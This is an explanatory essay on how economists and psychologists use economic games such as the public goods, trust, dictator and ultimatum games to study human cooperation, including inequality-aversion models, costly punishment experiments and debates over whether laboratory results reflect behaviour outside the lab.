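# Games as Tools for Studying Cooperation and Trust Between People

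## The games and how researchers use them

An economic game is an experiment in which people's choices set how much money, or how many points, they and others receive. Economists, psychologists and biologists use such games to study cooperation and trust. Helping a stranger in the game costs a participant money, and the experimenter knows exactly how much. The method grew out of game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the theory in 1944. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the best-known game at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, and Albert Tucker, a consultant there, named it the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. By the end of the 1950s, the psychologist Morton Deutsch was using games to study trust.

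### Games of cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment, and neither sees what the other is doing. Each either cooperates or defects. Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020), in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, illustrate it with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 dollars:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
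| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A defects** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets $3 by defecting and $2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting earns A a dollar more in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other player does. The same is true for B. Two players who care only about their own money will therefore both defect and get $1 each, when both could have had $2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could get $3 instead of $2 by defecting.

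Researchers call any situation of this kind a social dilemma: each person gains by acting selfishly, but all do better if all cooperate. The public goods game is the standard version for groups. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, gave each of four players 20 tokens, to keep or to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies whatever is in the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whether they contributed or not. A player's payoff is then

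20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

The 0.4 is the marginal per capita return, which is the multiplier of 1.6 divided by the group size of four. A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it, while a contributed token pays 0.4 to each of the four players, including the contributor, for a group total of 1.6. A dilemma exists whenever a contributed token returns less than 1 to the contributor and more than 1 to the whole group.

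If all four players contribute all 20 of their tokens, the fund holds 80, the multiplier turns these into 128, and each player ends with 32. If one player keeps all 20 while the other three contribute theirs, the fund grows from 60 to 96 and each player receives 24. The free rider ends with 44 and the others with 24, which is still more than the 20 each would have if nobody contributed. If only one player contributes all 20, that player ends with 8 and the others with 28. Selfish players are predicted to contribute nothing, because each token a player contributes loses that player 0.6 tokens whatever the others do.

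The commons game reverses the public goods game. The group begins with a shared resource, and each member decides how much to take. In the version that Haesevoets and colleagues used, the experimenters multiplied whatever four players left in the pool by a factor between 1.5 and 3 and split the result equally. Each player kept the full value of a unit taken but got back only 0.375 to 0.75 of a unit left behind, so a selfish player takes as much as the rules allow. Other versions run over several rounds, and whatever remains after each round grows. If it grows by a quarter, a pool of 100 units can supply 20 units a round indefinitely, because the remaining 80 become 100 again. Selfish players will still empty the pool if they expect the others to take whatever they leave.

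### Games of trust and giving

The trust game has two players, an investor and a trustee. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced it as an investment problem in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995). Both players start with 10 dollars. The investor moves first and may send any part of this money to the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee then decides how much to give back, if anything.

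If the investor sends 5, the experimenter triples it to 15, so the trustee holds 25 and the investor 5. If the trustee then returns 7.5, half of the tripled sum, the investor finishes with 12.5 and the trustee with 17.5, both more than the 10 they started with. If the trustee returns nothing, the investor finishes with 5 and the trustee with 25.

Game theorists work out what selfish players would do by starting at the last move and working backwards, which they call backward induction. The trustee moves last, and returning money would leave the trustee with less and bring no later benefit, so a selfish trustee keeps everything. An investor who foresees this sends nothing, and both players stay at $10. The trustee's choice follows from selfishness alone, but the investor's also depends on believing that the trustee is selfish. Even a selfish investor would do well to send money if more than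 a third of the tripled sum was likely to come back.

In the dictator game, one person, the dictator, receives a sum of money and divides it with another person who has no say. The dictator doesn't have to predict what the other person will do, and a selfish dictator gives nothing. Psychologists have built a personality measure from similar choices. In the version Haesevoets and colleagues used, people choose their preferred split in each of six hypothetical divisions between themselves and someone else. The researchers turn the answers into a single score, called social value orientation, for how much weight a person gives to another's outcome.

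### Why researchers care about departures from the prediction

In the five games, theory predicts that selfish players will defect, contribute nothing, take the maximum, send nothing and give nothing, respectively. People regularly do otherwise. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) report in *Economic Games*, a guide to the method for psychologists, that dictators give away 30% of their money on average. About a third give nothing, a third give something but less than half, and a third give half or more. In the original trust experiment, 30 of 32 investors sent money, and the average over all 32 was $5.16, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, an entry in an online handbook of experimental economics.

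Such results are consistent with game theory, in which a payoff stands for whatever a player prefers. Thielmann and colleagues point out that somebody who gives up money to benefit another can be perfectly rational. The prediction of zero comes from an extra assumption, that people want only to get as much money for themselves as they can. When participants depart from that prediction in a game they play once, there are broadly two explanations. They may have social preferences, meaning that they care about what others receive, or how others behave, as well as about their own payoff. Or they may have made a mistake, such as by misreading the rules, clicking carelessly, or failing to see what was in their interest. Investors in the trust game, and anyone who expects to meet the same people again, may also be pursuing their own gain, based on how they expect others to behave.

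Researchers therefore use the selfish prediction as a baseline, though few expect people to match it. They measure how far a choice is from pure self-interest, in dollars or tokens, and must then work out the reason for the difference.

### How they set up an experiment

Most of the standard design choices exist to remove one or another of these explanations.

Participants in a paid game have to give up real money to look generous, whereas anyone can claim to be generous in a questionnaire at no cost. The sums vary a good deal. Fischbacher and colleagues paid their students 27.6 Swiss francs on average, about $21 at the time, and regarded this as a relatively high stake. Haesevoets and colleagues had each student make 24 decisions and paid for one chosen at random, at one euro cent per unit, so an endowment of 20 units was worth 20 cents. Paying for one random decision is common. It gives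 participants a reason to take each choice seriously, since any of them might count, and they cannot make up for a generous choice in one trial with a selfish one in the next.

Anonymity removes the fear of what others will think or do later. Usually, participants never learn who their partners were. Berg and colleagues went further and ran their trust game double-blind, so that even the experimenters could not connect a decision with a person. They wanted to rule out reputation, binding agreements and the threat of punishment as reasons for sending or returning money.

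Whether people meet once or repeatedly matters because cooperating with a partner who remembers can lead that partner to cooperate later. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited colleagues to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other program's last move. A selfish person could reasonably play that way. One-shot play, in which people meet a partner or group only once, removes this selfish motive for cooperating.

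Playing only once also gives people no chance to learn the game. As a compromise, experimenters can have people play repeatedly in changing groups, so that they learn the rules but have almost no future with anyone in particular. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), participants played ten rounds of the four-person game described above. Some stayed in the same group throughout (the "partner" condition). Others joined a new random group of four every round, drawn from a session of usually 24 people (the "stranger" condition). In a "perfect stranger" condition, nobody met the same person twice.

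Selfish players are predicted to contribute nothing in all of these conditions, including with partners, as long as everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to contribute in round ten, the final round. Nothing that happens in round nine can change that, so nobody has a reason to contribute in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The prediction assumes that every player is selfish and knows that the others are. If some people reward cooperation, a selfish partner may earn more by cooperating for a while, so researchers who want to isolate concern for others tend to prefer strangers.

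Researchers assign partners and roles at random in these experiments, which prevents friends from pairing up. When they compare two versions of a game, they should also use random assignment to decide who plays which version. The two sets of people then differ only by luck, so if one set contributes far more than the other, the difference in the rules is the likely cause. Fehr and Gächter also had the same people play both with and without an option to pay to reduce another group member's earnings, and they varied which came first across sessions to see whether the order made a difference.

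In the strategy method, which goes back to a 1967 paper by the economist Reinhard Selten, researchers ask participants what they would do in every contingency instead of asking for one decision. Fischbacher and colleagues applied it to the public goods game with 44 students in groups of four. Each student first chose an ordinary contribution without knowing what the others would do. They then filled in a 21-row table, writing how much they would give for each average contribution, from 0 to 20 tokens, that the other three members might make. The roll of a four-sided die then selected one member of each group, whose table determined their contribution. The other three gave the amount they had first chosen.

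If those three contributed 4, 6 and 8 tokens, their average is 6, so the experimenters look up row 6 in the fourth member's table. If that row contains a 5, the fund receives 23 tokens and pays 9.2 to each player, and the fourth member finishes with 24.2. Any row might be the one that counts, so a careless entry can cost money.

The table separates players' preferences from their guesses about others. Someone who contributes little in the ordinary game may be selfish, or may be willing to give but expect the others not to. Each row of the table gives the others' average contribution, so players don't have to guess it, and a selfish player should write 0 in all 21 rows. Thirteen of the 44 students did so. Entries that rise with the others' average indicate conditional cooperation, which means contributing more when others contribute more. Since the students played only once, they could not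 have been building a reputation.

Participants can still make mistakes, so researchers usually test their understanding. The 44 students had to answer ten questions about the payoffs before they began, and all of them got every question right. Haesevoets and colleagues, by contrast, dropped 44 of 222 participants for failing too many check questions.

### From bare games to serious games

The wording in these experiments is deliberately dull. The fund is a "project", and punishing someone is "assigning points". Participants do not talk, and they have no names, history or story. Serious games, which have a purpose other than entertainment, are at the opposite extreme. The term is usually traced to Clark Abt's book *Serious Games* (1970). Abt meant games with "an explicit and carefully thought-out educational purpose", and added that they could still be entertaining. *Classifying serious games*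 records that his examples ran on mainframe computers or on paper. Such games already existed, since armies had long trained officers with war games and simulation games had spread from the late 1950s. According to Wilkinson's *A Brief History of Serious Games*, the term came into wide use only after 2002, when Ben Sawyer took it up for video games. It now covers games for training, therapy and persuasion as well as research. Serious games for research usually have roles, a story or a simulated world.

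Abt defined a game broadly, as independent decision-makers pursuing their objectives within some set of limits, so a prisoner's dilemma would qualify. Economic games and serious games can reasonably be placed on one scale, from bare to rich. The dictator game with an anonymous stranger is about as bare as a game can be. A dictator game with a charity as the recipient is a little richer, as is a social dilemma presented as a decision about vaccination. An experiment by Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner (1992) is richer still, because members of a lasting group shared a resource, could talk face to face and could pay to punish one another.

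In *The emergence of collaboration in serious games*, Almås and Giæver (2024) studied a game close to the rich end. Sixty-nine graduate students played it for about six hours in small groups. Each group ran a fictitious start-up company, agreed on roles and goals, and worked out how to protect its product with patents and trademarks. Cards brought new problems, such as an offer of collaboration from NASA, and earlier decisions shaped what the group could do later. The researchers watched the sessions and afterwards interviewed ten players and three facilitators. They could see people adapt to each other's strengths and weaknesses, which no public goods game with silent strangers would show. But the game had no payoff formula, so they couldn't work out what selfish players would do and compare that with what people did. The players were also all on the same side, working against the game,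 and nobody could profit by letting the group down. A serious game, however rich, has a conflict of interest between players only if its designer builds one in.

Bare games have the opposite weakness because they are abstract and mostly about money. Haesevoets and colleagues warn that this may dampen the processes that lead people to help each other in daily life. Much of the disagreement about these games concerns their external validity, or how far their results hold outside the experiment.

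Some researchers think that choices in games reveal a lasting concern for others that people also have outside the laboratory. Sceptics reply that the laboratory produces much of the behaviour, and that the same people might act quite differently elsewhere. Other researchers use games mainly to test rules rather than to measure people, for example to find out how a right to punish affects cooperation. Still others think that games in which silent strangers divide money are too unlike group life for researchers to learn much about groups from them, and that richer games are needed.

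## The view that games reveal lasting concern for others

The economists Ernst Fehr, Simon Gächter, Urs Fischbacher and Colin Camerer and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich largely interpret unselfish play as evidence of real concern for others. They think many people, though not all, have lasting social preferences that they bring into the laboratory, where the game only measures them.

Anyone who holds this view also has to explain selfish play. When people play a public goods game for ten rounds, most of them contribute nothing in the last round, which universal kindness can't explain. But people aren't all selfish either, because contributions stay high to the end when the same players can pay to punish one another.

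### A formula for disliking inequality

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, tried to explain both results with one assumption: besides selfish people, there are people who dislike unequal outcomes. They gave player i, in a group of n, this utility (a number for how much the player likes an outcome):

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ × [1/(n − 1)] × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ × [1/(n − 1)] × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

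Here xᵢ is player i's money, xⱼ is the money of another player j, and both sums run over all the other players. Only players who have more than player i add to the first sum, so it measures how far i is behind. Only players who have less add to the second, which measures how far i is ahead. Dividing by n − 1 turns each sum into an average. Alpha (α) is the weight the player puts on being behind, and beta (β) is the weight on being ahead. Both are zero for a selfish player.

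In the public goods game described earlier, a lone free rider ended with 44 tokens and the three contributors with 24 each. The free rider is 20 tokens ahead of everyone else, so with a β of 0.25 the outcome is worth 44 − 0.25 × 20 = 39 to them. Each contributor is 20 tokens behind the free rider and level with the other two players, which averages to 6.7 tokens behind, so with an α of 0.5 the outcome is worth 24 − 0.5 × 6.7, or about 20.7.

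Fehr and Schmidt assume that β, a person's dislike of being ahead, is never larger than α, the dislike of being behind. They also keep β below 1, since someone with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar only to be less far ahead. They set no upper limit on α. In a two-player game, a person with an α of 4 who is behind would be just willing to pay a dollar to reduce the other player's payoff by $1.25.

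If all four players contribute their 20 tokens, each ends up with 32. The marginal per capita return is 0.4, so a player who holds back one token gains 0.6 and each of the other three loses 0.4. The player is then one token ahead of each of them, which lowers the player's utility by β. Holding back the token therefore changes the player's utility by 0.6 − β, so the player strictly prefers to contribute only if β exceeds 0.6 and is indifferent if β equals 0.6.

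A contributed token always costs the player 0.6 and moves them one token down relative to everyone else. That drop is worth at most β, when the player is ahead of all the others. A player who is behind would fall further behind by contributing, and would lose α on top of the 0.6. Someone with a β of 0.5 may dislike being ahead quite strongly but will still contribute nothing, just like a selfish player.

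Having a β above 0.6 doesn't guarantee a contribution either. Suppose three such players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. If one of the three holds back a token, that player gains 0.6, comes a token closer to the free rider, and moves a token ahead of the other two. The net gain is

0.6 + α/3 − 2β/3.

Because α is at least as large as β, and β is below 1, this is always positive. One free rider is therefore enough to make the others stop contributing, however much they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt prove the general result. With these numbers, if even one player is below the threshold, the only equilibrium is that nobody contributes.

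Fehr and Schmidt took values of α and β from the ultimatum game to see whether the model fitted real data. In this game, a proposer offers to split some money with a responder, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. Most proposers offer 40% to 50%, and responders often reject low offers. Under the model, a responder with weight α rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is a third when α is 1. Based on these offers and rejections, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have a β of 0, 30% have 0.25 and 40% have 0.6.

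In a typical public goods game with a return of 0.5, a player will contribute only if their β is above 0.5. The chance that four random people all have such a β is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, so contributions should almost vanish. In 12 experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the final round. If players can punish each other, the same assumptions imply that 61% of groups can sustain full cooperation.

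Fehr and Schmidt rightly call this a crude test. Ultimatum offers only show that the 40% have a β above 0.5, so 0.55 would have fitted equally well. But in the punishment experiment, which had a return of 0.4, the cooperative outcome holds only if somebody has a β of at least 0.6, which is exactly the value they picked. The model also does badly in the dictator game, where it predicts that people give either nothing or half. In one experiment they cite, 60% of dictators gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt reply that a curved version of the formula would allow for such gifts.

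### Conditional cooperation and the decline of contributions

Fischbacher and colleagues measured willingness to contribute more directly, with their 21-row contribution table. The 44 students fell into these groups:

| Type | Students | Share | Average contribution in the ordinary decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 22 | 50% | 8.4 tokens |
| Free riders | 13 | 30% | 2.0 tokens |
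| Hump-shaped | 6 | 14% | 9.0 tokens |
| Other patterns | 3 | 7% | 12.7 tokens |

The "hump-shaped" students roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less and less as the others gave more. Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most of the rest gave somewhat less than the others, and only 11.9% of all conditional cooperators' entries were higher than the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues call this a self-serving bias.

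The rising entries count against some simpler accounts of generosity. People who only wanted the group to have more, or who enjoyed giving, would contribute the same amount whatever the others did, according to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*. Fehr and Schmidt's formula fits better, because someone who dislikes being ahead has a reason to give more when others do. But its predictions are again too extreme. If the other three all contribute the same amount, the formula implies that a player with a β above 0.6 matches them exactly and one with a lower β gives nothing. Only 17 of the 44 students did one or the other across the whole table.

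A mixture of types can also explain why contributions decline over repeated rounds, even if nobody's preferences change. For example, contributions will fall in a group of three conditional cooperators and one free rider if each cooperator contributes exactly what the other three members gave on average in the previous round.

1. In round 1 each cooperator contributes 12 tokens and the free rider contributes nothing.
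2. Each cooperator has seen two contributions of 12 and one of 0. The average is 8, so each contributes 8 in round 2.
3. The average of the other three is now 5.3, so each cooperator contributes 5.3 in round 3, then 3.6 in round 4.
4. Contributions keep falling by a third every round, and by round 10 each cooperator gives about 0.3 tokens.

The self-serving bias has a similar effect without any free rider. If four conditional cooperators start by giving 12 tokens each, and then each gives 90% of the others' average contribution in the previous round, they each give about 4.6 by round 10. Contributions fall faster when a group has both the bias and a free rider. An observer who saw only the last round would probably conclude that nearly everybody was selfish, even though three of the four players in the first example would have kept contributing in a group without a free rider.

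Fischbacher and colleagues offered this explanation tentatively. Their students played only once, so they inferred the decline from the tables rather than observing it. The argument also assumes that the tables stay the same as people gain experience. The main rival explanation is that people start out confused and slowly work out that keeping their tokens earns them more, which would also make contributions fall.

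### Paying to punish

If conditional cooperators stop contributing because they resent free riders, they might prefer to punish the free riders instead. Fehr and Gächter gave 112 students in Zurich that option. After contributing in each round, players saw what each of the others had given and could assign each up to ten punishment points. Every point removed 10% of the target's earnings from that round. The first two points cost the punisher one token each, later points cost more, and ten points cost 30 tokens in total.

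Suppose three players each contribute 20 tokens and the fourth contributes nothing and earns 44. A contributor who assigns two punishment points pays 2 tokens, and the free rider loses 8.8. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a contributor with an α of 4 would do this even with no hope of future benefit, because it shrinks the gap to the free rider from 20 tokens to 13.2. A selfish player would not punish in a final round, or when the group is about to break up. If all the players were selfish, nobody would fear punishment, and the option to punish would make no difference.

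It made a large difference. These are the average contributions, out of 20 tokens:

| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Round 10, no punishment | Round 10, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers (new groups each round) | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners (same group throughout) | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the partners contributed everything they had, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. Contributions jumped in the first round after the experimenters introduced punishment, before anyone had used it, so players seem to have expected others to punish.

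Players mostly punished people who gave less than the rest of their group, and they punished more heavily the larger the shortfall. Partners who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, enough to remove about two thirds of their earnings for the round. When partners were punished for contributing less than the maximum, they gave more in the next round 89% of the time, by 4.6 tokens on average.

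Partners might have punished because they expected to profit from a reformed free rider. The software shuffled the order of the other players on the screen each round so that nobody could follow one person's contributions over time, but a partner could still gain if the group improved. The strangers' behaviour is therefore better evidence of social preferences. In a further experiment, reported in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter ensured that no player met the same person twice, so if a free rider improved, only other people benefited. Cooperation flourished when players could punish but broke down when they could not, and Fehr and Gächter identified negative emotions towards free riders as the immediate motive for punishment.

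These experiments are central to a theory called strong reciprocity. A strong reciprocator cooperates with cooperators and punishes defectors, even when they will never benefit from it. The theory doesn't require everyone to behave this way. According to *The nature of human altruism* (2003), a minority of altruists can force a selfish majority to cooperate in some settings, while in others a few egoists can lead many altruists to defect.

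### The same person in different games

If these concerns are lasting, a person's choices in one game should help to predict their choices in another. Fehr and Schmidt drew this prediction from their model and suggested testing it by estimating each person's α and β from one experiment, then checking whether the person's behaviour in other games was consistent with them. Their own comparison can't show whether individuals are consistent across games, because it compared the ultimatum offers of some people with the public goods contributions of others. The 40% who offer an equal split might have little in common with the people who contribute. An equal offer can also be selfish, if the proposer fears rejection.

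Some evidence suggests that people behave consistently within a single game. In the study by Fischbacher and colleagues, the conditional cooperators also gave about four times as much as the free riders when making their ordinary contributions. After the experiment, the students filled in the table again hypothetically and gave almost identical answers, which makes it less likely that they had answered at random. But both sets of answers came from the same session and the same game, so they are weak evidence for a general trait, and the students may have remembered what they wrote.

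There are also reasons to doubt that a single factor lies behind all these choices. Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, argues in *Reciprocity* (2012) that returning kindness and punishing unkindness may depend on different psychological mechanisms. People who are reluctant to pay to punish someone might still readily give up the gain from exploiting a cooperator, although both are costs in the formula. Similar behaviour can also have different motives. A commentary published with Guala's article mentions an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues (2007), in which people who scored high on Machiavellianism, a manipulative and self-interested personality trait, cooperated when they expected punishment and behaved selfishly when they didn't. In a game with punishment, their choices could easily look like those of conditional cooperators.

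### Comparisons across societies

Most of the founding experiments used students in Western Europe and the United States. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), Henrich and colleagues argued that costly punishment can explain human cooperation only if it also exists outside student populations and accompanies cooperative norms and institutions. Experimenters therefore took the games to small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Guala confirms that people there also paid to punish in ultimatum and public goods games.

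Offers in the ultimatum game varied widely between societies. According to Guala, the most common offer is half in most Western societies, 40% in Japan and Israel, around 30% among the Au of Papua New Guinea, and 20% among the Hadza of East Africa. The lowest offers, of 15%, came from the Machiguenga in Peru. Henrich and other supporters of strong reciprocity conclude that societies develop different norms of fair division and enforce them through punishment. If so, the concern that games measure is partly learned, and Fehr and Schmidt's percentages describe particular populations rather than people in general. Offers are an imperfect measure, though, since a low offer may simply mean that the proposer does not expect a rejection.

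*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) compared more similar people by running the same public goods experiment with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten rounds with it, in which a player could pay one token to deduct three from another player. The table gives average contributions in seven of the cities, again out of 20 tokens.

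| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Contributions dwindled almost everywhere without punishment, much as they had in Zurich. With punishment, they held steady or rose in every city, but at very different levels. Punishment increased cooperation in 11 cities, though the statistical evidence was weak in some, and it made no significant difference in the other five.

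The cities differed only slightly in how harshly people punished those who gave less than they did, but much more in what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, punishing someone who gave as much as the punisher or more. This was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some other cities people punished high contributors as much as low ones. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90 across the 16 cities. Revenge probably explains some of this punishment, because people who were punished in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next.

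Herrmann and colleagues also compared the results with surveys of each country. Antisocial punishment was stronger where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. This is only a correlation, based on one group of students per city, and Boston and Muscat differ in many other ways. But it fits the idea that students bring their society's norms into the laboratory.

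The result only partly supports the social-preference view. People in every city paid to punish free riders, which supports the claim that this motive is widespread. But under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, nobody has a reason to pay to hurt someone who has contributed more and earned less. Fehr and Schmidt accept that some people enjoy being ahead, but calculate that a free rider would punish a contributor only if that enjoyment were implausibly strong. A fuller account of what people care about would have to include revenge and perhaps a wish to dominate, both of which can destroy cooperation.

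### Does anyone pay to punish outside the laboratory?

Guala accepts that costly punishment is a real experimental effect but questions what follows from it. He distinguishes a narrow reading, on which punishment experiments measure people's attitudes, from a wide reading, on which they reproduce the process that sustains cooperation in everyday life. Camerer and Fehr, for instance, suggest that hunter-gatherers share food because people would punish anyone who didn't. Guala thinks supporters of strong reciprocity slide from the narrow reading to the wide one, and that the wide one needs evidence from the field.

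Guala looked in anthropologists' studies for punishment that leaves the punisher worse off and found very little. People in small societies do sanction one another, but mostly through gossip, ridicule and moving away, which do the punishers little harm. In 171 episodes that Polly Wiessner recorded among Bushmen in Botswana, 8% had bad consequences for the punishers. Wiessner cautiously took this as support for strong reciprocity. Guala objected that her count includes broken friendships and the loss of a group member, and that only 2% of the episodes involved a physical confrontation.

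One of his examples is Cephu, a hunter among the Mbuti of central Congo, whom Colin Turnbull described in 1961. The Mbuti hunt together with a line of nets. Cephu secretly placed his own net in front of the others' and caught the first animal. The group mocked him, called a meeting and told him he was free to leave, but his group of a few families was too small to hunt alone. He apologised, and the others took his meat and ate it. Cephu suffered a material loss, as free riders do in the laboratory, but no single person bore the burden of punishing him and nobody destroyed anything of value.

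Written rules can also let people punish without losing money. From about 1200 to 1800, villages in the Trentino region of the Italian Alps adopted charters for managing their common pastures. These provided for guards, who kept a third of every fine they collected. Guala also notes that most experiments protect punishers from retaliation. In those that don't, targets retaliate against about a quarter of punishments, and punishment no longer increases cooperation.

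In a reply published with the article, Gächter argues that effective punishment should be hard to observe. If free riders know that others will punish them, they contribute, and nobody has a reason to punish. He cites an experiment in which groups of three played together for 50 rounds. Contributions fell from 9.5 tokens to 3.7 without punishment, but averaged 17.6 over the second half when players could punish. Players used 14.2% of their opportunities to punish in the first half and 5.1% in the second. In the group with the median level of cooperation, nobody punished anyone from round 19 onwards. Gächter compares this to a queue, which stays orderly because people expect to be told off if they push in.

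This is a good explanation of why field researchers might see little punishment, but it doesn't show that people follow rules because they fear costly punishment by individuals. Gossip and expulsion would also become rare once they deterred people from breaking rules. Field researchers can learn more from what people do when someone breaks a rule, and the cases Guala collected mostly show sanctions that were collective or demanded little of the punisher.

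Herbert Gintis and Fehr answer, in another reply, that strong reciprocity never required punishment to be uncoordinated or harsh. They argue that people dislike even verbal criticism, and that group punishment still needs people willing to join in. They think a predisposition to reward good behaviour and punish bad behaviour motivates organised sanctions. That may be right, but organised sanctions are less persuasive evidence of unselfish motives than the experiments were. Someone who pays 2 tokens to punish a stranger in a final round has no selfish reason to do so, whereas someone who gossips about a cheat they live with may have several.

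Guala does not extend his objection to conditional cooperation. He cites evidence for it from surveys and field experiments as well as the laboratory. He also allows that the urge to punish may help explain why people set up institutions like the Trentino charters.

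## The view that the laboratory produces much of the behaviour

Sceptics accept that people give up money in these games but doubt that they would do so elsewhere. Some doubt that participants mean to be generous even in the laboratory.

The worry dates back to at least 1977, when the psychologists Dean Pruitt and Melvin Kimmel reviewed twenty years of experimental games and complained that researchers had paid too little attention to how their results applied outside the laboratory. They also explained much of the cooperation without appealing to kindness. They argued that players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma gradually realise they can't exploit each other for long, start to want mutual cooperation, and cooperate if they expect the other player to do the same.

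### Scrutiny, context, stakes and participants

Thirty years later, the economists Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, put similar doubts into a formula. A person i who takes an action a has the utility

Uᵢ(a, v, n, s) = Mᵢ(a, v, n, s) + Wᵢ(a, v)

W is the effect of the action on the person's wealth, and v is the amount of money at stake. M is the person's moral gain or loss from the action, which depends on how much the action harms others, how strong the social norm against it is (n), and how closely other people scrutinise it (s).

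In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a person has the same α and β in every situation, whereas in Levitt and List's, someone with unchanging preferences may give generously when s is high and nothing when it is low. Levitt and List accept that people have social preferences, but they think that the laboratory increases the moral pressure against selfishness, so researchers who generalise from games will overestimate how much these preferences matter elsewhere.

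Participants know that an experimenter will record and study what they do. In an experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994), 22 of 48 dictators (46%) gave away at least $3 of their $10 under normal conditions. When the experimenters could not find out who had given what, only 12 of 77 (16%) did. Levitt and List acknowledge that two other studies cast doubt on this result. The investors in the original trust game were also anonymous to the experimenters, and nearly all of them still sent money, though they may have hoped to profit. Levitt and List also cite Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler (2005), who found that a picture of eyes on the screen raised the share of dictators who gave something from 55% to 88%. But when Northover and colleagues (2017) combined many such experiments, they found no overall effect on generosity.

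List's work with sports card dealers is more persuasive, because the same group of people traded in the laboratory and at a card show. In the laboratory, dealers supplied better cards to buyers who offered more, though nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to the dealers' stalls at the show, where the dealers did not know they were in an experiment. There, price and quality were only weakly related if the dealer expected no repeat business or thought the buyer couldn't have the card graded. Workers on a British fruit farm behaved in a similar way. Each picker's hard work lowered the others' pay, and pickers held back for one another's sake only when they could see each other working.

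Experimenters also have little control over what a game reminds people of. The Orma of Kenya recognised the public goods game as a harambee, a collection that households make for a school or a road, and gave generously. Participants elsewhere may treat a one-shot game as the start of a relationship, because most of their daily dealings are with people they will meet again. A selfish person who did this would appear to have social preferences. If people adjusted fully to the prospect of meeting again, groups that stay together should cooperate more than changing groups of strangers, as they did in Zurich. But in the 15 studies that James Andreoni and Rachel Croson reviewed, the fixed groups cooperated more in six, the changing groups cooperated more in five, and the two did not differ in four.

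The evidence on stakes and participants is weaker. When Jeffrey Carpenter and colleagues raised the amount to divide from $10 to $100, the median dictator's gift fell from 40% to 20% of the total, although it rose from $4 to $20. Levitt and List suspect that people who volunteer for experiments are unusually keen to please. Card dealers who had refused to come to the laboratory treated buyers somewhat worse at the show, though the difference was not statistically significant. But students recruited during a class gave more than volunteers did, and chief executives in Costa Rica were more trusting and more trustworthy than students.

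### What dictators do when they can take

In the usual dictator game, the dictator can only give money or keep it. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), List gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5 to divide. About 70% of the dictators gave something. When he also let dictators take $1 from the other player, about 35% gave something, and when they could take all $5, about 10% gave something.

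This is a serious problem for theories in which people care only about who ends up with how much. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a dictator gives money away because being ahead bothers them more than the money pleases them. Taking a dollar would put them further ahead, so the formula predicts that they will ignore the new option and give exactly what they gave before, but about half of the expected givers did not do so.

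Nicholas Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving: altruism or artefact?*, also found that people who would otherwise give can switch to taking when the game allows it. He considered two explanations. Participants may use the options to guess what the experiment is about, and someone who is handed money and asked how much to give will probably conclude that they should give some. Alternatively, the options may change which choices seem decent. Keeping everything is the meanest choice in the standard game, but it seems fairly restrained when the dictator could have taken the other person's money.

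Bardsley thought his data favoured the first explanation. The second leaves more room for lasting moral concern, though that concern would be with behaving acceptably, which a formula about payoffs can't capture. The second explanation also fits List's finding that many dictators took less than they could have.

### Earned money and real money

Dictators usually divide a windfall, and people may be more generous with money they did not earn. When List had both players work for their money, most dictators neither gave nor took.

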